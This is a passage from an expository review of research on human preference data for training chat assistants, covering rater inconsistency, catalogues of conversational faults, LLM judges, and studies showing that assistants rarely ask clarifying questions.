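All these methods have to infer which difference between two replies decided a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct those inferences. Its method prompts a language model for reasons to choose each option, condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and finds a direction in the embedding that matches each one. After each choice, the person sees what the method would infer from it and can remove or change those inferences. The final estimate balances the choices against these corrections.

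In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the model to the named dimensions made it better at predicting new choices, and people's edits improved it further. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found dimensions for chatbot replies but did not run either experiment on them. Those dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with roughly 14 to 17% in the other three domains, so the method may work less well for chatbots.

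### Qualities that do not vary

None of these methods can get round the fact that choices carry no information about a quality that never differs between the candidates. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. If a quality q adds wq to a reply's score, where w is how much raters care about it, its contribution to the gap between two scores is

w(q_A − q_B)

If A and B have the same amount of q in every pair, q contributes nothing to the choice, whatever the value of w. We therefore can't tell from the recorded choices whether raters care about q intensely or not at all, and collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help.

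Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about their values, but the two datasets can measure different preferences because their replies varied in different ways. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked a single model for four replies with diverse values, so they differed more in substance, such as whether they suggested practical steps or a change of attitude. Developers can run WIMHF's first two steps before they pay any raters, to check whether the replies differ in the ways they want to study.

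The regression by Chen and colleagues, which compares replies to a single message, has the same limit. Written comments do not, because a person can ask for something that none of the candidate replies offered. That is a good reason to collect comments alongside choices, even though comments in PRISM barely improved predictions of which of the offered replies people chose.

### Ratings made up on the spot

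Inferring raters' criteria from their choices also assumes that they had criteria. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is often false for questions about values. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Some people answer without having any opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form a constructed preference, a judgment made on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

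Ghafouri and colleagues first searched PRISM for people who had scored an identical reply, from the same model and to the same prompt, more than once. In 44 cases, the person's scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a standard response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

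These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that their classification was "interpretive". They called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a plausible preference about the exchange, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were put in that category. PRISM's participants also scored each reply alongside alternatives. A plain greeting might score 100 next to a worse one and 50 next to a better one, and the researchers did not match cases by the alternatives shown. If this explains some of the differences in scores, the effect on training would be smaller than it looks, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only which reply scored higher.

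The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning and called a rater strongly inconsistent if their ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. Ratings differed by that much in 16.7% of 281 comparisons and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about boron levels and automatic shutdown.

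This is reasonable evidence that wording can change a judgment of harm, but it comes from only three pairs, and people were rating requests, not an assistant's replies. The paired prompts are also not perfectly equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app without exploiting it, while the second comes from someone who claims to be studying penetration testing and does not rule out exploitation, so a careful rater might see a difference.

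Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters judged prompts less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of this filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The gap may arise partly because raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

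Judgments made on the spot can still follow a pattern. In the PRISM data, the weights that Chen and colleagues estimated from opening replies also predicted which of two later replies from the same model a participant would prefer, though only 54.8% of the time. Length again had the largest weight. Random answers tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a slight shared preference for longer replies adds up, and a reward model can learn it even if no rater would name length as a priority.

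## Faults that spoil casual conversation

Hosking and colleagues tested single replies to single prompts, so they could not detect faults that appear only as a conversation continues, such as repetition or forgetting what the user said. Researchers who build chatbots for casual conversation have catalogued these faults in much more detail. Most of their chatbots are now obsolete, but the research still shows how reliably people recognise each fault and how much it matters to the user.

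### Marking behaviour turn by turn

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, a method in which raters mark whether each of 16 behaviours is present in every chatbot turn of a conversation. Some of these behaviours are neutral or welcome, such as following up on what the user said or introducing a new topic. After testing all 16, Finch and colleagues kept eight faults and one good behaviour, showing empathy.

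For the main study, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations of about 30 turns each with four chatbots. Experienced annotators then marked the behaviours. To qualify, they practised on three specially edited conversations, with their mistakes explained, and had to make few mistakes on the third. The researchers also split the behaviours into eight small tasks, because people in an early pilot struggled to keep track of long lists. Agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.18 in that pilot to 0.49 in the next, where each task covered at most four behaviours. More annotators in the second pilot had graduate training, but agreement among graduates alone also rose, from 0.39 to 0.50.

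Other raters judged the same conversations by more common methods, scoring qualities such as consistency and relevance from 1 to 5 or choosing the better of two conversations. Raters agreed more on most ABC-Eval behaviours than on most of these scores and choices.

Their agreement was still only moderate. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023), reported how two sets of raters had marked the same 1,634 replies. The kappas below follow from those figures, assuming both sets marked each fault about equally often.

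| Fault | What raters looked for | Replies marked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense error | Contradicting or misunderstanding common knowledge | 20% | 0.44 |
| Irrelevance | Interrupting the topic with unrelated information | 16% | 0.46 |
| Lack of empathy | Misunderstanding emotions or reacting badly to them | 14% | 0.44 |
| Ignoring | Passing over what the user just said | 10% | 0.57 |
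| Contradicting the user | Denying or misremembering what the user said earlier | 9% | 0.44 |
| Redundancy | Needlessly repeating earlier information | 8% | 0.55 |
| Factual error | Getting specialist or encyclopaedic knowledge wrong | 7% | 0.65 |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicting the chatbot's own earlier statements | 6% | 0.41 |

Raters agreed most about factual errors, perhaps because they could compare a claim with an outside source. They agreed least about self-contradiction, where they had to remember an earlier statement and decide whether the new one conflicted with it.

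### Which faults went with poor conversations

To find out which faults mattered, Finch and colleagues tested how well each behaviour predicted the overall rating from the student who had held the conversation. Other people marked the faults, so one person's general dislike of a chatbot could not produce the link by itself. Hosking and colleagues had suspected that kind of bias in their own data.

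Faults of empathy, relevance and consistency were all associated with lower ratings, and common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors. Most of these faults still added information when the researchers put them into one regression, so they were at least partly distinct. Factual knowledge, including factual errors, predicted quality poorly. Hosking and colleagues also found that factual errors had little effect on scores, which may be reasonable for casual conversation. Someone chatting about pets may care more that the chatbot forgot their dog's name than that it got the breed's history wrong.

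Comparisons between whole conversations gave the least information about particular faults. Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six possible pairs of four chatbots each measure could distinguish with statistical significance. The rate of self-contradiction distinguished five pairs, and the rate of redundancy distinguished three. When raters chose the more consistent of two conversations, their choices distinguished only one pair. Marking the nine final behaviours took longer, at about 15 minutes per conversation, than a comparison on all eight qualities, which took about four minutes.

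This is a warning for preference training, which usually relies on comparisons. A choice between two candidates may hardly reflect contradictions that people can find when they examine each turn. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the raters compared separate conversations, which could be about different subjects. Raters in preference training normally compare replies to the same history, where a difference is easier to notice.

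The chatbots date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so their error rates are out of date. About 10% of their replies ignored the user, 10 to 20% contained something irrelevant and 15 to 20% violated common sense. Fewer than 1% were hard to understand, and offensive replies were almost absent, so the study provides little evidence about how much people mind offence. Even small error rates add up over a conversation. A 30-turn conversation contains about 15 chatbot replies. If each has a 10% chance of ignoring the user, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%.

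### Errors of form and content

*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) groups 17 errors by how much of the conversation a reader must read to notice them. A reader can spot an utterance error from the message alone, a response error by comparing the message with the user's last one, and a context error by comparing it with the conversation so far. A society error breaks wider social norms. At each level, the taxonomy separates errors of form, which break a convention of language or conversation, from errors of content.

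| Level | Errors of form | Errors of content |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Uninterpretable, ungrammatical | Meaningless combination of words, clearly wrong information |
| Response | Ignoring a question, request, proposal or greeting | Ignoring what the user expected |
| Context | Unclear intention, unexplained change of topic, missing information | Self-contradiction, contradicting the user, repetition |
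| Society | Offensiveness | Lack of common sense |

The difference between form and content is clearest at the response level. In one example, a user asks whether the chatbot has any favourite sweets, and it answers only "Yes". This is a proper answer in form, but it ignores the user's obvious wish to hear which sweets the chatbot likes. A reply about sports would break the form because it would ignore the question.

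Higashinaka and colleagues built this list from two earlier ones. They had derived the first mainly from Grice's maxims, and the second by grouping more than 1,500 comments in which researchers described chatbots' mistakes. To compare the three lists, they had two experts and ten crowd workers use each one to label 599 faulty messages from 80 Japanese conversations. They measured agreement with a form of Fleiss' kappa adapted to allow several labels per message. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to larger groups.

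| List of errors | Kappa, experts | Kappa, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on theory | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Based on comments | 0.362 | 0.427 |
| Integrated | 0.567 | 0.488 |

The researchers think the theoretical list did badly because Grice described cooperation between people, and his maxims are hard to apply to a conversation already full of errors. The list based on comments did better but covered only the mistakes of existing systems.

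These kappas are not directly comparable with those for ABC-Eval, whose raters had to find errors as well as name them. Here the raters only had to name the error, because at least 15 of 30 earlier annotators had already judged each of the 599 messages to be an actual or possible breakdown in the conversation.

### How acceptable replies can make a poor conversation

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has moved to Leeds for a job, knows nobody there and has a dinner with her new colleagues on Friday. The assistant congratulates her, tells her nerves are normal and suggests joining a club to meet people. She says she might try badminton but is worried about the dinner. The assistant replies that badminton is a sociable way to keep fit. She asks whether Friday will go all right, and the assistant says it is sure it will. Finally she admits she never knows what to talk about at dinners.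 The assistant repeats that nerves are normal and that a club would help her meet people.

All four replies are polite, clear and harmless, and each has some connection with the message before it. Yet after four replies the user has had no help with the dinner. The two lists would describe the faults as follows:

| Reply | Fault in the conversation | ABC-Eval | Higashinaka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
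| Badminton is sociable | Drops the dinner, her main worry | Ignoring, though only in part | No close match |
| Friday will go well | Takes no initiative | No fault listed; lacks a follow-up | Ignoring what the user expected |
| Nerves are normal, join a club | Repeats the first reply | Redundancy | Repetition |

Raters could reasonably disagree about the badminton reply because it responds to half of her message. Lack of initiative is even harder to label because it is something the assistant did not do. ABC-Eval's original 16 behaviours included follow-ups, but the final nine do not. Preference data has a similar gap if both candidate replies to her question about Friday offer only reassurance.

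Some repetition also escapes a check for repeated information. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) examines repeated tactics in emotional support. For a tactic T, its measure of "stickiness" is

P(T appears in this turn | T appeared in the supporter's previous turn)

Stickiness measures how often a supporter repeats the same kind of response in the next reply. If four of ten reassuring replies are followed by more reassurance, the stickiness of reassurance is 0.4. Average stickiness was 0.266 for human supporters in 50 conversations and about twice as high for language models in 322 conversations. Measures of overlapping words and meaning did not reveal this difference, so a model can become repetitive by reassuring the user every time, even in new words. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the figure may not describe current assistants.

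### Defensive replies to criticism

Another fault appears only when the user objects to something the chatbot said. For *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021), crowdworkers wrote objections to offensive messages in conversations, and the researchers tested how chatbots of the time responded. Many attacked the user or ignored the objection. Facebook's BlenderBot apologised in only 19.2% of cases. Adding a safety filter that changed the subject reduced the attacks, but nearly 10% of the filtered chatbot's replies were still attacks, and it ignored criticism more often than the others. The researchers note that people also become defensive when criticised, and that this is common in the online discussions used to train chatbots.

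Ung and colleagues then collected 7,881 conversations in which a crowdworker responded to the objection graciously, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards, about 90% of the chatbots' replies to criticism were apologies. When raters chose which reply would lead to a more civil conversation, they preferred the retrained BlenderBot to the original 83% of the time.

This shows that example replies can correct a conversational fault without preference training. A correction can also go too far. One version used the word "sorry" in 25% of its replies in ordinary conversation, and only 40% of those replies suited the context. The researchers traced this to a difference between the two sets of training conversations, which the model could use as a false cue that an apology was needed.

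### Complaints about voice assistants

More recent evidence about what bothers users comes from spoken conversations. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) collected ratings from 776 people who each spoke to one of seven AI models for up to ten minutes. Some chatted freely, while others worked towards a goal such as planning meals or booking a flight. Of the 741 who left comments, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. GPT-5.2 summarised these comments, drew up 25 categories of complaint and assigned each comment to one or more.

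| Complaint | Share of the 621 |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speaking style | 42.8% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow responses | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Too much detail | 17.2% |
| Misunderstanding what the user wanted | 13.2% |
| Too little initiative | 9.2% |
| Wrong or unreliable information | 4.7% |
| Too much agreement | 2.3% |
| Losing track of the conversation | 1.9% |

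Gan and colleagues group robotic style, stilted conversation and excessive detail as faults of conversational quality. At least one of the three appeared in 352 of 621 comments (56.7%). The paper also attributes 78.9% of dissatisfaction to these faults, but that figure matches 490 mentions divided by 621 comments, which counts a comment more than once if it mentions more than one fault.

The most frequent complaints are not necessarily the most important. Participants' ratings of naturalness correlated with their overall satisfaction at 0.63, the lowest of the four specific ratings. Response quality and task effectiveness both correlated with it at about 0.78. Participants also had to explain their ratings, including the one for naturalness, and the instructions urged them to be critical. Many complaints were mild. For example, one participant merely wanted a little "side chatter".

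The largest category applies least to text, because many of its complaints were about a monotonous voice. Five of the seven models used a separate program to produce their speech. Some participants objected to bookish wording, which can also occur in text. Outside this category, stilted conversation, excessive detail or both appeared in between 19% and 36% of the comments, depending on how many mentioned both.

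Readers may judge those two faults differently than listeners do. Participants complained that numbered lists made the conversation stilted and that long answers made them lose track. But for written replies, Movva and colleagues found a preference for lists and headings, and Chen and colleagues found a preference for length. Listeners can't skim a list or skip a paragraph as readers can, so a model trained on preferences for written replies could be tiresome to listen to. This might help explain why two of the open models drew many complaints about excessive detail, though Gan and colleagues did not test the cause.

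The less frequent complaints need similar caution. Assistants may lose track of hour-long conversations much more often than ten-minute ones. Users who enjoy being agreed with will not report agreement as a fault. When an assistant misunderstood what someone wanted, a clarifying question might have helped, but the categories do not record whether it asked one.

### Finding the faults automatically

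Marking every turn by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges. In 2023, Finch and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 the conversation so far, the next reply and the definition of one behaviour, then asked for its reasoning and a yes or no. The published figures imply kappas between ChatGPT and human raters of about 0.10 for ignoring the user and 0.36 for factual errors, with the other faults in between. Human raters agreed with each other more than with ChatGPT on every fault. ChatGPT flagged 696 replies as ignoring the user, while people flagged about 170.

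Many of ChatGPT's mistakes in labelling chatbot conversations involved failing to use earlier information or misunderstanding ordinary life. In one conversation, the chatbot wished a user a wonderful trip although the user had none planned, and ChatGPT did not label this as contrary to common sense. ChatGPT's labels cost about two cents for each behaviour in each conversation, compared with 29 cents to $1.96 for a person's.

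Later models still had difficulty naming faults. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) gave GPT-4o definitions of all the error types in a dataset but examples of only some. On the ABC-Eval conversations, it named the correct type 28 to 47% of the time for types with examples and 25 to 49% for types without, depending on how many types had no examples. Random guessing was right about 10% of the time. GPT-4o did worse on two datasets of synthetic conversations. The researchers' own system, trained for this task, was right 46 to 75% of the time on ABC-Eval for the types it had seen in training.

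GPT-4o made some of its mistakes because the error definitions overlapped. For example, it confused common-sense errors with replies that were hard to understand. The test was also artificial, because every conversation ended in an error and had a single correct label. Petrak and colleagues therefore did not measure how often a judge would find fault with a good reply, which was the main mistake ChatGPT made when detecting replies that ignored the other speaker.

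Judges seem to do better when they only have to choose between replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a GPT-5 judge compared replies written with access to all or only part of the earlier conversation. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on staying on topic. However, only one person did the check, the judge was the researchers' own, and the agreement figures aren't corrected for chance. GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4o, so the better result may come from the model as well as the easier task.

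Researchers already use judges for finer distinctions. *MEDAL* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to mark eight faults, based on ABC-Eval, in more conversations than people could affordably check. It found that factual errors were the fault even the stronger chatbots struggled to avoid. The judge in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) checks for topic drift, contradiction, repetition, the wrong form of reply and unsupported claims. It must choose the most harmful fault and cite the turns where it occurs, which makes its verdict easier for a person to check.

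Developers can turn such lists into rubrics for training, but any mistakes the judge makes become part of the reward. If a judge wrongly marked ordinary changes of subject as ignoring the user, the assistant would learn to stay on a topic too long. Human labels are an imperfect standard for catching such mistakes because people agree only moderately about most of these faults.

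## Failing to ask what the user means

People in conversation rely on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. If a friend says "see you at the usual place", you understand her only because you both know which place she means. According to the psychologist Herbert Clark, speakers build common ground as they talk, by showing that they have understood each other and by checking when they are unsure. Researchers call these moves grounding acts.

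An assistant and a new user share very little context. Someone who asks for help with "my report" has a particular report and reader in mind but hasn't described either. The assistant can ask about them or guess. A guess may be polite, fluent, relevant and even correct, so it is hard to recognise as a fault. Neither of the two lists of errors from research on casual conversation has a separate entry for guessing instead of asking.

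The three grounding acts that matter most here are clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments. In one English lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks a clarifying question, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. For example, when a man says his colleagues are upset that he is leaving for a new job, a supporter asks whether he is happy about the new position. An acknowledgment, such as "I see", shows understanding and lets the other person continue.

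The two kinds of question are easy to confuse, but you can tell them apart by putting "O.K." in front. "O.K. Are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural because the supporter has understood what came before. "O.K. Do you mean a head girl?" sounds odd because the teacher would be accepting a statement while asking what it meant.

### Putting a model in the expert's place

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and language models use these grounding acts in the same situations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons in a chatroom, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each point where the expert (the supporter, teacher or persuader) wrote a message, GPT-3.5 wrote its own from the same conversation history. That history always contained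 only the human messages, so each of the model's messages could be compared with the one the expert wrote at that point. GPT-4 labelled the main grounding act in each message, and its labels largely matched the researchers' own on a test sample.

| Setting | Follow-up questions, human / GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgments, human / GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions, human / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
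| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain grounding acts, which is the average of the three reductions they give for the separate acts. Weighting the nine comparisons in the table equally gives a slightly smaller gap of 73%. The gap varied widely, and in the English lessons GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers did.

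Clarifying questions were rare even among the human experts, who asked one in fewer than 4% of their messages. The researchers read 160 cases in which a human supporter used a grounding act and the model did not. Of the cases they could classify, only 17% were clarifying questions, while 44% were acknowledgments that showed empathy and 39% were follow-up questions. The gap in acknowledgments also depends on a strict definition. A message counted only if it did nothing else, so a chatbot reply that expressed understanding and then gave advice did not count.

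Timing matters as well as frequency, because a question in the wrong place is a nuisance. Shaikh and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the model matched the human expert in when it used each act. In the emotional support conversations, kappa was 0.12 for follow-up questions, 0.03 for acknowledgments and 0 for clarifying questions. For comparison, they gave 50 of the same conversation histories to pairs of therapists or counsellors and had each person write the next message. Kappa between the members of these pairs was 0.36, 0.29 and 0.48 respectively, although the last figure is based on only four clarifying questions. Trained people therefore agree only partly about when to ask, so no assistant could match all of them.

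### Testing whether training caused the gap

OpenAI does not publish how it trained GPT-3.5, so Shaikh and colleagues trained a model themselves. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which a language model, not a person, judged the replies. They saved ten copies of the model at even intervals during each stage and ran the emotional support test on every copy.

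SFT had no detectable effect on the model's agreement with the human supporters, but agreement, measured by kappa, fell as DPO went on. The correlation between the amount of DPO and kappa was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifying questions, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline.

The copies differed only in how much training they had received, so comparing them gives better evidence of cause than comparing two companies' products. But the decline was small, and the correlations measure how steady it was, not how large. Between the SFT model and the DPO model, kappa fell from 0.18 to 0.15 for follow-up questions, from 0.27 to 0.19 for acknowledgments and from 0.12 to 0.10 for clarifying questions, with margins of error of 0.08 or more. The ten copies also came from a single training run, so they are not ten independent tests.

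Among the model's grounding acts, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of its messages, but acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. The paper's abstract describes a reduction in grounding acts, but in this model the more consistent change was that the acts moved further from where people would use them.

UltraFeedback itself suggests one reason. Shaikh and colleagues found a question of some kind in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. (They also give 18.35% as the figure for the whole dataset, which is probably a slip.) These shares put a limit on how well questions did. Let *a* be the percentage of pairs in which both replies contain a question. Among pairs in which only one does, the reply with the question wins this share of the time:

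(13.77 − a) / (13.77 + 18.35 − 2a)

The value is at most 43%, which it reaches when *a* is 0. This is a mild dislike, but training can magnify it. If a reward model attributed the whole difference to the question, a 43% win rate would correspond to a score gap of about 0.29. With the β of 0.2 used in the first section's example, training to the maximum would cut the odds of a reply with a question to about a quarter of their starting value.

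The count includes every question, even quiz items and polite offers of more help. Replies with questions may also have lost for other reasons, such as giving less information. Because a language model made the choices, they do not show what human raters would have preferred.

For evidence on human preferences, Shaikh and colleagues used versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on a mixture of human feedback, including the choices that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. One version was trained with DPO and another with PPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF.

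| Version of Llama 7B | Follow-up questions (kappa) | Acknowledgments (kappa) | Clarifying questions (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.0% (0.14) |
| After SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| After SFT and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| After SFT and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

Agreement with human supporters fell for all three acts under both methods, as it had with synthetic preferences. Clarifying questions again did not clearly become rarer: their rate fell slightly after DPO and rose slightly after PPO, from 2.24% to 2.58%, though their timing got worse in both cases. The paper gives no margins of error for these versions, and clarifying questions were so few that the changes in their rate could easily be chance. The results support the claim that preference training of this period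 made models worse at judging when to ask. They do not show that it removed a habit of asking, because the models rarely asked clarifying questions even before this training.

All of these models are now outdated, so the experiment's rates may not hold for assistants in use today. The experiment is still useful for what it suggests about the training data.

### Why a rater may choose the guess

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters choose before seeing what a clarifying question would lead to, so a complete answer based on a guess at what the user means may look better to them, even if they don't dislike questions. Zhang and colleagues present this as speculation and did not test it on human raters.

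Suppose a user asks about the rules of football without saying which kind. The assistant's best guess is right with probability 0.6. Getting the right answer immediately is worth 1 to the user, having to correct a wrong guess subtracts 0.5, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1.

Value of guessing = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

Value of asking = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Asking what the user means is better when it would inconvenience them less, on average, than guessing. If a wrong guess is five times as inconvenient as a question, the assistant should ask unless its guess is more than 80% likely to be right. But a rater who sees only the next reply compares a guess that provides an answer with a question that doesn't, and may choose the guess.

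Even raters with perfect foresight could favor guessing what the user means when asking would be better on average. For example, ten raters might interpret a request in the same proportions as users do. For six of them, the guess is right and worth 1, while a clarifying question is worth 0.9. For the other four, the guess is worth 0.5 and the question is still worth 0.9. The guess wins six votes to four, although it is worth 0.8 on average and the question 0.9. Each vote records which reply a rater preferred but not by how much, so six advantages of 0.1 outweigh four of 0.4. The same would happen if the ten were users voting on replies to their own requests.

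With the same β of 0.2, training to the maximum on those votes would multiply the odds of guessing over asking by about 7.6.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the user answers and that the answer makes clear what they meant. If the effort of answering took 0.25 off the value of asking, guessing would be the better choice. But the example shows that asking raters to think ahead may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues instead propose letting people answer the question and see the result before they judge, then averaging the judgments over the different readings of the request. Training on simulated versions of these judgments improved their models' answers.

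### Questions in real chat logs

The 2023 experiment put a model into conversations between people. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied people using assistants for their own purposes. It used logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which one person plays the assistant and helps another with tasks such as bookings. GPT-4o-mini labelled the acts in each message.

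Users clarified in 6% of their turns and assistants in 2%. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as assistants did. In 45% of their turns, assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants in MultiWOZ. An assistant that is unsure whether the user wants a story or a plan for one can supply both, which may spare the user a question but leaves them to find the useful part. Supplying both also suits raters who favour longer replies, as Chen and colleagues found in PRISM.

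The AI assistants clarified no less often than the people who played assistants in MultiWOZ, who also did so in only 2% of their turns. The threefold difference in clarification reflects how much the AI assistants' users had to clarify, whereas MultiWOZ's users did so in 3% of their turns. However, MultiWOZ's tasks were more clearly defined than many requests to a chatbot, and a human assistant might well have asked more questions if faced with WildChat's prompts. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences in the tasks make direct comparison difficult.

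Users of the AI assistants also corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. When the researchers also counted acknowledgments inside longer replies, they found that the assistants used too many, which can mislead users into thinking the assistant has understood.

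Misunderstandings tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn tried to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the previous turn had also tried to fix one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but some requests are harder than others and would lead to repeated misunderstandings however the assistant replied. Studies of multi-turn instructions separate these explanations better because they give models the same details either all at once or later in the conversation.

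### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat that tests whether a model asks for clarification when it needs to, and only then. To choose the messages, they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict what a user would do next from the user's message alone. They reasoned that someone who types only "write me a resume" will eventually have to supply more information, whatever the assistant replies.

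| Predicted next move by the user | Example of an opening message | Reply that scores a point |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the answer | Asks for a short name for a technical blog | Follow-up question |
| Fix a misunderstanding | "I need to remove a heart" | Clarifying question |
| Clear up an uncertainty | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarifying question |
| None of these | Asks how to convert one data type to another | Neither kind of question |

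The published scores cover models from 2024 and early 2025, all since superseded. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 25.3%, Claude 3 Opus scored 24.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%. The average across all models was 23.2%, below the 33% the researchers give for random choice.

The models scored near 25% because they almost never asked a question. The four groups of messages are about equal in size and only the last needs no question, so a model that never asks gets that group right and the other three wrong. The models were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on about 2% of the rest. The small differences between their scores are therefore weak evidence of which was better at asking.

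Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.5% when the researchers used their prediction model to decide when to add an instruction to ask what the user means. This shows that even a small model can ask when told to. But the method had an advantage it would lack elsewhere, because the prediction model was trained in much the same way as the one that selected the test messages, though on separate data.

The correct answers in RIFTS are also debatable. The prediction model was only modestly accurate, scoring 0.61 where guessing would score 0.5, although RIFTS includes only messages it had predicted correctly. And a user who asks a follow-up question did not necessarily need the model to ask one before answering. Many people who ask what causes tailbone pain, for example, would rather read the common causes first. A low score on RIFTS is therefore good evidence that a model rarely asks questions, but weaker evidence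 that users would have been better off if it had asked more often.

RIFTS does at least measure the behaviour directly. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), an audit of benchmarks, RIFTS scores clarification and repair, but CURATe, which tests whether assistants carry a user's safety needs from one turn to the next, does not.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

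A model might fail to ask because it cannot detect that a request is ambiguous. Su and Cardie tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They had ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first answer the questions and then judge whether each was ambiguous.

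Most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60 to 80%, but when responding they almost always answered without asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate and even less likely to ask.

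The title of the paper overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success with ambiguous questions came from labelling too many questions ambiguous. The answering task also called for an answer, which is a reason not to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards replies people rate as helpful, but they did not compare models before and after such training. Their results fit that explanation, but they would also fit models having learned from web text to follow factual questions with answers.

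More recent models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions in software. Each model had 100 sessions of simulated office work, with instructions that left out important details, and could use a tool to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

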